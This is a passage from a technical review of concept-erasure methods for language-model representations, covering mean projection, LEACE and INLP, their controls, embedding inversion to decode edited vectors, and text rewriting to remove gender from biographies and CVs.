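Jiang used a more direct control, choosing random directions whose variance was within 20 percent of the probe direction's. Deleting one of these lowered the models' accuracy by at most 0.4 percent of its original value in all 32 settings. For experiments that push a vector in some direction, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) recommends a similar correction, taking the difference between two random vectors generated with the same covariance as real ones.

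An even simpler option for mean projection is to shuffle the concept labels and recompute the class averages. The resulting directions are unrelated to the concept, but they tend to point where the vectors vary most, because the averages of two random groups differ most there.

Matching on variance can also make a control too weak. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions account for 90 percent of the variance in GPT-2's final vectors but have almost no effect on its predictions. Pushing the vectors along the eight directions of highest variance changed the predicted probabilities about a fifth as much as pushing them equally far along random directions. If a control deletes such directions, removing almost any concept will seem to have a large effect by comparison. It is safer to run both controls and trust an effect that exceeds both.

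### Giving the labels back

Random deletion can't show whether an edit also removed information that is only correlated with the concept. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control, which gives the correct labels back to the model. They assigned each label, such as "noun" or "verb", its own set of 32 numbers and attached the matching set to each edited vector. They then trained these numbers and the output layer to predict words, keeping the rest of the network frozen. If the edit removed only the grammatical label, accuracy should recover.

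Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy after mean projection rose to between 96.75 and 96.81 percent for all three properties. LEACE gave nearly identical results. With INLP, accuracy reached 87.06 percent for dependency labels, 92.23 percent for fine tags and 96.56 percent for coarse tags.

Mean projection's score of 97 percent is higher than BERT's original 94.12 because the model now receives correct grammatical labels and extra training. The fair comparison is therefore with unedited vectors given the same labels and training. Elazar and colleagues found that these raised the accuracy of unedited vectors by 3 to 4 points, to roughly 97 or 98 percent. Mean projection comes within about a point of that. INLP's 92.23 is about 5 to 6 points below it, so INLP had destroyed other useful information.

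In the same table, the edited vectors have unexpectedly low scores before the labels are added back. Mean projection scores 0.24 percent for dependency labels, compared with 79.49 percent in the earlier test. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues explain that they removed part of the output layer's software, a container that runs several operations in order, to make room for the extra numbers. Without it, even a good vector produces poor predictions. The low scores therefore reflect the altered output layer, and the apparent gain of more than 95 points doesn't measure how much the labels helped.

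This control is also easy to pass. INLP left the fine-tag vectors with about a sixth of their original rank, yet a retrained output layer still reached 92 percent accuracy when given the labels. Retraining can repair a distortion that would badly affect the frozen model, so recovery shows that the necessary information survived, but not that the original drop came only from losing the concept. Training the output layer on the edited vectors without the labels would help to separate distortion from loss of the concept. If accuracy still recovered, distortion would be the more likely cause of the drop.

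### Which predictions change

A model that has lost only its grammar should make grammatical mistakes. Elazar and colleagues looked for such mistakes in BERT after using INLP to remove information about coarse part-of-speech tags. BERT's accuracy at filling in hidden words fell from 78.0 to 4.3 percent for conjunctions such as "and" and from 82.3 to 16.6 percent for determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent for nouns. In some sentences, the predictions "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final".

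In 12,700 places where the text had a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, BERT proposed a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. General damage could lower accuracy on all kinds of words, but it would not so clearly make BERT confuse one part of speech with another. This increase is therefore stronger evidence that BERT relies on the tags than the overall drop in accuracy is.

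Mean projection had a similar but narrower effect in the tests by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues. It cut accuracy by 68 points for determiners and 80 for conjunctions, but by only 5 for nouns and not at all for verbs, whereas INLP cut accuracy by 16 points for nouns and 10 for verbs. The samples appear to be small (the percentages for determiners fit a total of just 34 words), so all but the largest differences are weak evidence.

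### One layer or every layer

Researchers can also edit an earlier layer and let the later layers run. Those layers may then rebuild what the edit deleted, because they still receive the neighbouring words. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than normal. When they removed the tags from higher layers instead, the drop was 17 to 46 points.

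*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a similar recovery in a small language model that had memorised several texts. Deleting the direction that distinguished memorised text reduced a probe's signal from 0.643 to 0.161 at the edited layer. Two layers later the signal had partly returned, and the model still recited the texts. A small change in behaviour after an edit to one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

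The choice of method can change which layer appears to matter most. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP deleted 360 and had its largest effect at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had earlier used INLP and found the largest effect at layer 11, but they had subtracted the effect of random deletions, so the peak at layer 6 may reflect general damage to the model.

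To prevent later layers from rebuilding a concept, Belrose and colleagues introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They could not simply compute all the edits from the original model, because each edit changes the vectors that reach the next layer. The procedure therefore works upwards:

1. Run the texts as far as the first layer and fit LEACE to the vectors there.
2. Edit those vectors and pass them through the layer.
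3. Fit a new edit to the vectors that result, and continue in this way to the last layer.

They removed parts of speech from seven language models and measured the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. They also tested SAL, in the version that is equivalent to plain mean projection. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
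|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL (mean projection) | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Deleting random directions had almost no effect, so the models evidently depend on something in the directions that the two methods deleted. But Belrose and colleagues warn that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much parts of speech matter, because SAL also damages other features. Errors at one layer carry over to the next, which makes the gap between the two methods much larger than it was for a single layer of BERT.

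The last row suggests that LEACE overestimates it as well. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use the meaning of the context, so it should do better than one that predicts from word frequency alone. All seven models did worse than this frequency baseline after SAL, as did three of the four Pythia models after LEACE. At least part of their loss must come from layers receiving vectors they cannot process properly.

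One way to look for such damage is to test the model on a task that doesn't need the removed concept. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to remove syntax from translation models, then tested whether a linear classifier could still translate single content words from English to Japanese, which requires no syntax. Performance fell only slightly, which suggests that the removal did little damage to the vectors, although a newly trained classifier could again have adapted to some distortion.

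### Race and gender in hiring decisions

When the goal is fairness, the model's decisions matter more than whether every trace of the concept is gone. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They changed only the names on the CVs, to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and compared the interview rates.

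Instructions not to discriminate worked well in simple prompts but often failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. Adding details about Meta raised the bias of Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across all models and prompts, the bias reached as much as 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

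Karvonen and Marks then edited four models whose internal vectors they could access. They started from the difference between the average vectors of two groups, computed on a separate set of artificial examples, but their method differs from plain mean projection in three ways:

- They divide each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation, then rescale the result to length 1. This gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot.
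- They set each vector's component along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups, where plain mean projection sets it to zero.
- They edit the vectors for every word piece at every layer, and treat race and gender together.

With the first change, the method no longer guarantees equal class averages. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The scaled direction is then proportional to (1, 0.5), and deleting it leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4), which a linear classifier could use to identify the group.

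The edit nevertheless reduced the bias to below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 in all of them. An edit could also achieve this by making a model accept everyone, so the other measurements matter. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the cost varied by model:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
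|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Setting the component to zero worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 in early tests, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this may be because Gemma-3's internal vectors are unusually long. In such a model, zero can be far from any value the later layers normally receive, while the midpoint lies between the two groups. For a frozen model, setting the component to a typical value can therefore matter as much as choosing the right direction.

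Another test replaced the names with mentions of membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. The edit greatly reduced this bias, even though its directions came from examples that stated race or suggested it through names. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it, but it isn't conclusive, because colleges also differ in prestige and in other ways that the deleted directions might partly capture.

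## Turning an edited vector back into text

A changed prediction shows that an edit affected a model, but it provides little information about which parts of a biography's content the edit altered. Several researchers have therefore tried to turn edited vectors back into text so that people can read the difference.

### Why an edited vector has no text of its own

An encoder turns a text into a vector but has no built-in way to turn a vector back into text. There are only finitely many texts of, say, 64 word pieces, so their vectors are separate points with gaps between them. Mean projection moves a vector to a new point by arithmetic alone, and usually no text has exactly that vector.

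With some encoders, no text can produce the edited vector. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) scaled the vectors from three encoders to length 1. If such a vector has a component of 0.3 along the deleted direction, plain mean projection shortens it to about 0.95, so it can't match any text's vector. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the length, but can make the class averages differ again.

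A decoder therefore has to look for a text whose vector lies near the edited one. If s is the original text, enc the encoder, f the edit and dec the decoder, the new text is

s′ = dec(f(enc(s))).

Researchers call s′ a string counterfactual because it should show how the text would read if only the concept had changed. But the decoder can change the text too, so any difference between s and s′ may come from the edit or the decoder.

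### Embedding inversion

The usual decoder comes from privacy research. Many companies store vectors instead of texts in their databases, partly on the assumption that nobody can read them. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this is unsafe. Given a vector e, their method, Vec2Text, looks for the text whose own vector has the highest cosine similarity to e. Trying every possible text would take too long, so they trained two networks, both based on a language model called T5:

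1. **Guess.** The first network writes a text from e. A small additional network expands e into 16 vectors, which T5 reads in place of words.
2. **Re-encode.** The original encoder computes the vector ê of this guess.
3. **Compare.** Subtracting ê from e shows how far the guess is from the target, and in which direction.
4. **Correct.** The second network reads e, ê, their difference and the guess, and writes a better text.
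5. **Repeat.** Steps 2 to 4 continue until ê is close enough to e or the rounds run out.

One of their examples is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess described Gass as an artist born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second reached 0.99 and had the right year and occupation, but the wrong day and town. The third had all the facts right and lacked only a comma, which the fourth added. A guess can therefore have a similarity of 0.99 and still contain factual errors.

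For passages of 32 word pieces encoded with GTR, a widely used text encoder, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds, 40.6 percent of the guesses matched the text exactly. This rose to 92.0 percent when the program kept several candidates in each round and selected those closest to e. Seputis and Langerak (2025) repeated the test with the published networks in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and got 94.0 percent. In a separate comparison without the wider search, 52.0 percent of texts were exactly right after 50 rounds when the second network received the vector from re-encoding its previous guess, but only 4.2 percent were when it didn't.

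Longer texts are harder to recover exactly. Morris and colleagues exactly recovered only 8.0 percent of passages of about 81 word pieces from an OpenAI encoder's vectors. Using fewer rounds of correction also reduces exact recovery. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and no wider search, and they exactly recovered 11.1 percent of short instructions from GTR vectors and 24.5 percent from a newer OpenAI encoder's vectors. Most of their other reconstructions were still close in meaning.

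The decoder is also very sensitive to small changes in the vector. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate of GTR's vectors. Document search got only about 2 percent worse, but BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, fell to 13 percent of its former value. Seputis and Langerak rounded each coordinate to 8 bits, and on one dataset BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 while search quality didn't change.

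Noise of this size moves a 768-coordinate vector by about 0.28 in total. Mean projection moves a vector of length 1 equally far when the vector's component along the deleted direction is 0.28. The comparison is loose, because the noise spreads over every direction and the projection changes only one. Still, it suggests that a decoder may change much of a text for reasons unrelated to gender.

### Three edits to biographies

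In *Intervention Lens* (2024, revised and renamed in 2025), Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues used this kind of decoder to read edited vectors. They used GTR to encode biographies of up to 64 word pieces from *Bias in Bios*. They trained the decoder only on unedited vectors, first from general passages and then from biographies.

One of their edits was LEACE, which deletes the same direction as mean projection but moves the vectors less on average. The other two replace one gender with the other. MiMiC, from Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, gives the vectors of one class the same average and covariance as those of the other. For a single coordinate, its formula is

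x′ = μ₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(x − μ₁),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the original class, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the target class. Suppose men average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and women average −1 with a standard deviation of 3. A man at 3 is one standard deviation above the men's average, so he moves to 2, one standard deviation above the women's. Singh and colleagues proved that no other affine edit matches both quantities with a smaller average squared change. If only the averages have to match, the smallest edit adds the difference between the averages to every vector in the class.

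MiMiC+ applies MiMiC and then moves each vector further by twice the difference between the class averages. The average vector for men therefore moves three times the distance between the two averages and ends up twice that distance past the average for women. The published formula subtracts the averages in the wrong order, but the results are consistent with a push towards the target gender. Unlike LEACE, both methods require the gender label of each text they edit, because they move the vectors for women and men in opposite directions.

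### What readers saw

Avitan and colleagues recruited five annotators to label the person in each text as male, female or unclear. The table gives percentages for the original texts, then for the decoded ones, with 100 texts in each row.

| Edit | Original subject | Male | Female | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | women | 11 → 66 | 85 → 26 | 4 → 8 |
| LEACE | men | 92 → 64 | 5 → 32 | 3 → 4 |
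| MiMiC | women | 3 → 82 | 97 → 17 | 0 → 1 |
| MiMiC | men | 90 → 9 | 10 → 86 | 0 → 5 |
| MiMiC+ | women | 12 → 84 | 87 → 16 | 1 → 0 |
| MiMiC+ | men | 91 → 9 | 9 → 88 | 0 → 3 |

After LEACE, the decoded texts had almost the same gender split whether the original biographies described women or men. The erasure worked in the sense that the gender in a decoded text revealed little about the gender in the original, although samples of 100 could miss a difference of 10 points. But few of the decoded texts were gender-neutral, and about two thirds described a man.

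Some decoded texts were inconsistent about gender. One, decoded from a woman's biography, began with "He has helped" and then used the name Diana for the same person. Another, decoded from a man's, used both "She" and "Mr. Robinson". The annotators had no option for mixed texts, so it is unclear how common they were.

Singh and colleagues describe a similar problem with toxic language. Erasing information about toxicity from a language model's vectors may stop the model from distinguishing toxic text from harmless text, and the model could then produce toxic text more often. In both cases, a vector that carries no information about a concept can still lead to text that expresses it.

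### Why the default may be male

The decoder was trained on real biographies, and English biographies in the third person nearly always contain "he" or "she", so it produces one or the other even when the vector favours neither. Men were the subjects of 52 percent of the short biographies. Random sampling in this proportion would preserve that share, but the decoder searches for the most likely text, which can turn a slight preference for "he" into a large majority.

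The position of the edited vectors could also matter. LEACE moves both class averages to the overall average, which may lie on the "he" side of the point where the decoder switches pronouns. GTR or T5 may also have learned to treat male as the default from their original training texts. Some of the male readings come from the annotators, who read 11 percent of the women's original biographies in the LEACE sample as being about men.

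The study can't separate these explanations because the annotators never judged gender in texts decoded from unedited vectors. Nobody knows how often the decoder turns women into men without an edit. Researchers could try a second decoder, such as the one in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), which needs no training for a particular encoder. If that decoder also produced texts mostly about men after LEACE, a quirk of the first decoder would be a less likely cause. Researchers could also move a vector in small steps between the two class averages and record where the pronoun changes.

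The annotators' results come from a frozen decoder, so they are not evidence that LEACE protects anyone's privacy. A decoder retrained on vectors edited with LEACE could learn to use nonlinear traces of gender, just as a newly trained network can. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) retrains the decoder on vectors with added noise to imitate a determined attacker.

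### Decoding without an edit

The best control for the decoder is to reconstruct each biography from its unedited vector. Differences between the original and this reconstruction come from encoding and decoding alone, so further differences after an edit can tentatively be attributed to the edit.

Avitan and colleagues used unedited reconstructions as a control when measuring perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. Measured with Mistral 7B, the original biographies had a perplexity of 22.62, the unedited reconstructions 18.17, and the edited versions between 18.29 and 19.14. Decoding made the texts more predictable, probably by replacing unusual details with common phrases, while the edits changed perplexity little by comparison. Low perplexity doesn't mean that a text is accurate, because a false birthplace can be as predictable as a true one.

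The readability results are worse than the paper suggests. When annotators compared women's biographies with their LEACE-edited versions, they preferred the original 55 times, the edited text 16 times and neither 29 times. The paper finds no significant preference because it tests whether the original won more than half of all 100 comparisons, including the ties. Without the ties, the original won 55 of 71, which is very unlikely by chance. The paper didn't test the readability of unedited reconstructions, so the decoder may be responsible for much of this loss.

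Avitan and colleagues also compared word frequencies in the edited and unedited reconstructions. After LEACE, words like "him", "mr" and "authority" became more common in women's biographies, and words like "classrooms", "compassion" and "babies" became less common. In men's biographies, "ms", "colleagues" and "grace" became more common, and "elite" and "mentor" became less common. The changes in pronouns and titles are easy to interpret. The other words are weaker evidence of gender stereotypes, because the method can rank rare words highly, and the same lists include fragments such as "kau" and "1903021515".

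In some texts, the edits seem to have changed profession along with gender, as one would expect when the difference between the class averages includes both. The unedited reconstruction of one man's biography said that the American Board of Pediatrics had certified him. After MiMiC changed the gender to female, the certificate came from an "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics". In another text, MiMiC+ turned a man with an MD into a woman with an RN, a nursing qualification. These are only two examples, and decoder errors could have contributed, but they show a kind of unintended change that a single accuracy score would not reveal.

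### Counterfactuals as training data

String counterfactuals can also serve as extra training examples. If every biography of a male surgeon has a female version with the same profession label, a classifier is less likely to associate surgery with men. Avitan and colleagues trained profession classifiers on several versions of the biographies and tested them on real biographies. The gap in this table is the difference in true-positive rate between women and men.

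| Training texts | Profession accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.42% | 14.27 |
| Unedited reconstructions only | 81.52% | 13.69 |
| Originals without overt gender words | 85.33% | 11.22 |
| Originals plus LEACE counterfactuals | 86.59% | 12.95 |
| Originals plus MiMiC counterfactuals | 86.12% | 12.13 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ counterfactuals | 85.76% | 10.59 |

Training on reconstructions alone lowered accuracy by almost 5 points, even though the vectors were unedited. The decoder had lost or altered details that help identify professions. Some of the drop may instead come from overlap between the training and test texts. The paper reports the same numbers of men and women for its training texts as for the short biographies in its development set, and the classifiers were tested on that whole set. If the training texts are those short biographies, more than a third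 of the test biographies also appeared in training, which would favour every classifier trained on originals.

Adding counterfactuals to the originals avoided the loss of accuracy and reduced the gap. But deleting pronouns and other overt gender words reduced the gap to 11.22 points, and only MiMiC+ did better. Its advantage of 0.63 points may be noise, since the paper reports standard deviations of about 0.01 for some gaps. These are probably fractions, which would make them about one percentage point.

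The experiment also lacks a classifier trained on the originals plus their unedited reconstructions. That comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from training on a second, slightly different version of each biography. Without it, the fall from 14.27 to 12.95 points is weak evidence that erasing gender with LEACE helped.

### Replaying a language model's choices

Researchers may not need a separate decoder when the model they edit writes text itself. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reuses the random numbers behind the original text. A language model can select its next word by adding a random number to each word's log probability and taking the highest total. Suppose "he" has a log probability of −0.5 and "she" −1.5, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are −0.2 and −0.6, so the model writes "he". If an edit makes both log probabilities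 −0.7, the same random numbers give −0.4 and 0.2, and the model writes "she".

The random numbers are kept fixed so that differences between the texts come from the edit rather than from chance. For an existing text, the method first infers random numbers that could have produced it. In the paper's experiments, common edits had considerable unwanted side effects. The approach doesn't apply to the sentence vectors in the biography experiments, because an encoder such as GTR doesn't generate text.

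### One counterfactual for each class

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, September 2026) connects erasing a concept with replacing it. It starts from the idea that an ideal erasure gives the vectors of every class the same distribution and never sends two vectors from the same class to the same point. Each erased vector then corresponds to exactly one original vector in each class. To find the female counterpart of a man's vector, one erases gender from it and then reverses the edit that erases gender from women's vectors.

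In the MiMiC example, men average 2 on the single coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, and women average −1 with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting the class average and dividing by the class's standard deviation gives 1 for both a man at 3 and a woman at 2, so the original points are each other's counterfactuals.

MUtE extends this to many dimensions by repeating two steps. It applies the same rotation to all the vectors, then adjusts each coordinate separately for each class so that its values follow a standard normal distribution. The first adjustment moves the median of every class to zero, so a counterfactual differs from its original mainly along the line between the class centres. Later rounds match the rest of the distributions. A classifier must first predict the class of each vector, and a wrong prediction moves the vector in the wrong direction.

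Using MUtE to erase gender from BERT vectors of the biographies reduced a nonlinear network's accuracy at predicting gender to 53.2 percent, about the same as always guessing "male". Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0 to 70.2 percent. In the text experiments, however, Saillenfest decoded only the counterfactual vectors, not the erased ones.

Those experiments used Morris and colleagues' decoder and the GTR vectors of 628 biographies, each with fewer than 32 word pieces. A program created a reference for each biography by swapping the gendered words in the original text. The first row below shows the result of encoding and decoding these references, which is roughly the best score any edit could achieve with this decoder. "Switched" is the share of gendered words, such as "he" and "her", that match the target gender.

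| Vector decoded | BLEU against the reference | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Reference text itself | 78.68 | 98% |
| Original plus the mean difference | 61.00 | 46% |
| Linear optimal transport (MiMiC) | 60.45 | 65% |
| MUtE | 32.93 | 85% |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 31.18 | 92% |

MUtE switched many more of the gendered words than the simpler edits did. Saillenfest says the simpler edits got higher BLEU scores because they left most of the text unchanged, including the gender. This is a fair criticism of BLEU, but MUtE's low score still counts against it. The references differ from the originals only in their gendered words, so an ideal edit would score close to 79.

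In one example, the original text described a man with a degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. MUtE correctly changed "He" to "She", but it moved the college to South Carolina and awarded the doctorate at an "Eric University in Pennsylvania". MiMiC kept these facts but wrote "He received her BA". Neither text shows the original with only the person's gender changed.

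To make a classifier fairer, it may be better to train it directly on the edited vectors than to decode them into text first. Saillenfest also trained profession classifiers on 50,000 original vectors and their 50,000 MUtE counterfactuals. The true-positive-rate gap fell from 17.1 to 10.5 points, and accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.1 percent. Counterfactuals made by adding the mean difference did worse on both measures, with a gap of 13.6 points and accuracy of 73.9 percent.

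### What LEACE can and cannot predict for mean projection

No published experiment seems to decode vectors after mean projection. The closest is the row in which Saillenfest adds the difference between the class averages. Mean projection removes this direction, so a vector has the same projection before and after the shift. But the shift moves a vector by the full distance between the class averages, while mean projection moves it to a fixed position along that direction.

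This shift switched only 46 percent of the gendered words. If the decoder chose pronouns using a single linear score that clearly separated women from men, moving the average man to the position of the average woman should have switched most of these words. The decoder probably also uses nonlinear patterns. Mean projection would leave those patterns in place, so some of the original gender could reappear in the decoded text.

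The LEACE results only partly indicate what mean projection would do. A decoder retrained for each method would have the same information to work with, as a retrained classifier would. If mean projection restores the overall average, it also moves the class averages to the same place as LEACE does, so a mostly male default would be unsurprising. The split could still differ from LEACE's roughly 65 to 30, because the individual vectors end up in different places and Avitan and colleagues' decoder was frozen. Mean projection also moves vectors further on average than LEACE does, so it might damage more of the other content.

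Plain mean projection sets the component along the deleted direction to 0, which could produce a very different default. If women average 3 and men average 1 in that direction, 0 lies beyond the men's average, so a frozen decoder might write about men almost every time. If the averages were swapped, it might write about women instead.

A direct test would be simple to run with existing tools. Researchers could decode the same biographies from unedited vectors and from vectors edited with each version of mean projection, with LEACE, and by deleting a random direction with similar variance. Annotators would then judge gender in all five sets of texts, including the unedited reconstructions that the existing study left out.

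## Removing the concept by rewriting the text

The concept can also be removed by rewriting the text before an encoder turns it into a vector. Unlike mean projection, rewriting does not guarantee equal class averages, but anyone can read what changed, and the edited text works with any encoder. Rewriting also avoids the decoding errors that make texts produced from edited vectors hard to interpret.

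### Deleting, cutting and rewriting

Consider an invented biography: "Maria Keller is a surgeon in Leeds who specialises in breast cancer. She worked part-time while her sons were small. She also coaches a netball team." There are three common ways to remove her gender from it:

- **Deleting words.** A program blanks out names, pronouns and titles. The second sentence becomes "_ worked part-time while _ sons were small."
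- **Cutting passages.** An editor removes the two sentences about family and hobbies and leaves the first as it was.
- **Rewriting.** A language model, told to hide the person's gender, might write: "This Leeds surgeon treats breast cancer, has combined work with raising a family and coaches a local sports team."

| Clue | After deleting words | After cutting passages | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
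| Name and pronouns | gone | the name remains | gone |
| Part-time work and children | remains | gone | vaguer |
| Netball | remains | gone | gone |
| Breast cancer specialism | remains | remains | remains |

Cutting works best when the concept is confined to a few passages. Here every sentence contains a name or a pronoun, so cutting all those that reveal gender would leave nothing. The specialism remains after all three edits because it also describes her career, and removing it would make her profession harder to recognise. Text editing therefore has the same conflict as vector editing when the concept and the task are correlated.

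### Gender in scrubbed biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that classifiers could guess gender from scrubbed biographies about two thirds of the time. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) repeated the test with nine newer and older encoders on FairCVdb, a synthetic dataset of 24,000 CVs with equal numbers of women and men. A small neural network predicted gender with 96.9 to 99.5 percent accuracy from the original biographies and 74.5 to 80.2 percent from the scrubbed ones. The network also received facts such as education and experience, so the text may not account for all of the remaining accuracy.

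The encoder made only a modest difference. Averages of static fastText word vectors gave the lowest score on scrubbed text, and OpenAI's larger embedding model gave the highest. Gender was still easy to predict from the fastText averages, which ignore word order, so many of the remaining clues are probably in the choice of words.

The researchers also compared scrubbing with adversarial training, which changes the network's internal vectors. One part of the network learns to predict gender from these vectors, while the layers that compute them learn to make that prediction fail. The networks were trained to predict suitability scores that had been deliberately biased by gender, as past hiring decisions might be. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys then took the 100 best candidates by unbiased scores and counted how many of them each network also ranked in its top 100. The table shows the difference,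 in percentage points, between the shares of men and women among those 100 candidates that each network found.

| Encoder | No edit | Adversarial training | Scrubbed text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 62.7 | 19.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| BERT | 52.6 | 48.6 | 15.0 | 23.2 |
| RoBERTa | 54.5 | 21.2 | 12.9 | 25.0 |
| OpenAI, larger model | 48.8 | 39.1 | 15.1 | 11.1 |

Scrubbing did better than adversarial training for eight of the nine encoders, and adding adversarial training to scrubbing sometimes widened the gap. The 100 candidates include about 50 of each gender, so one person changes a share by about 2 percentage points, and small differences in the table mean little. Adversarial training has no guarantee like that of mean projection, so mean projection could give different results on the same CVs.

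### GenWriter

Soundararajan and Delany (2025), in *GenWriter*, tried to make biographies of women and men read more alike. Their method borrows sentences from biographies of the other gender:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, turns the sentences of 500 biographies into templates such as "[Name] graduated from [University] in [Year]".
2. To rewrite a sentence about a woman, the program searches for the most similar template from a man's biography on the same subject, such as education or work. For a sentence about a man, it searches the women's templates.
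3. GPT-4o fills in the template with details from the original biography. If no template is similar enough, the sentence stays as it is.

They rewrote 300 biographies of nurses and surgeons, trained a BERT classifier on them to predict the profession, and tested it on 9,764 biographies that they had not rewritten. They also tested the simpler method of asking GPT-4o to write each biography as someone of the other gender would. The gaps below are the true-positive rate for men minus the rate for women.

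| Training texts | Accuracy | Gap for nurses | Gap for surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 89.55% | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o alone | 85.11% | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Rewritten by GenWriter | 89.15% | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Soundararajan and Delany report that GenWriter reduced the gap by 89 percent for nurses and 62 percent for surgeons, compared with 44 and 12 percent for GPT-4o alone. These percentages come from gaps rounded to two decimals, so GenWriter's reductions could be anywhere from 82 to 95 percent for nurses and from 53 to 71 percent for surgeons. The test set has only 502 male nurses, so five of them can change the gap for nurses by a percentage point. The paper gives one result per method, although a classifier trained on 300 texts can vary noticeably between training runs.

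GenWriter deliberately keeps names and pronouns, so it doesn't hide anyone's gender. It changes what the classifier learns about the phrasing of women's and men's biographies. The researchers didn't measure how well gender could be predicted from the rewritten texts. They also didn't test a version that borrows templates from the same gender, so some of the improvement could come from making all the biographies more uniform rather than from exchanging women's and men's phrasing.

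### Rewriting to hide an attribute

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 people in the United States to rewrite short texts so that a language model could no longer infer a personal attribute such as age, location or occupation. Only 28 percent of the rewrites worked. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, did worse, and ChatGPT did better. People most often paraphrased the text, which was the least effective strategy. Making details more general or ambiguous worked better, such as by changing "netball" to "a local sports team".

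In 2024, Nicolas Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues asked several language models to remove sentiment from texts while preserving the rest of the content. Classifiers could still detect the original sentiment in the rewritten texts, and human editors struggled with the task too. Sentiment is a hard concept to remove because it affects word choice throughout a text.

### Side effects of rewriting

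A rewrite can add information as well as remove it. In the GenWriter experiment, GPT-4o alone called one nurse "dedicated" and one surgeon "highly skilled", though neither description was in the original sentences. GenWriter avoided such praise, but it sometimes added claims from the borrowed template. One nurse's biography gained a reference to undergraduate studies at an unnamed university, and one surgeon's gained an average patient rating with the number left blank.

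Even asking a language model only to rephrase a text or correct its grammar can change what the text suggests about its author. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, collected texts by people whose traits they knew and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them. They applied classifiers trained on original texts to both versions. The table shows the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

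| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

Rewriting removed most of the classifiers' advantage over guessing for age, but only about a third of it for gender. The classifiers weren't retrained on the rewritten text, so the drop doesn't prove that the information was gone.

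After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers also erred in consistent directions, more often judging authors to be older, male, Democratic, less extraverted and less empathetic, and to have stronger moral concerns. Newer models may shift these judgements differently. The usual check on meaning compares the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts. It would not have revealed these errors, since 87 percent of the similarity scores were above 0.95.

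### Rewriting twice

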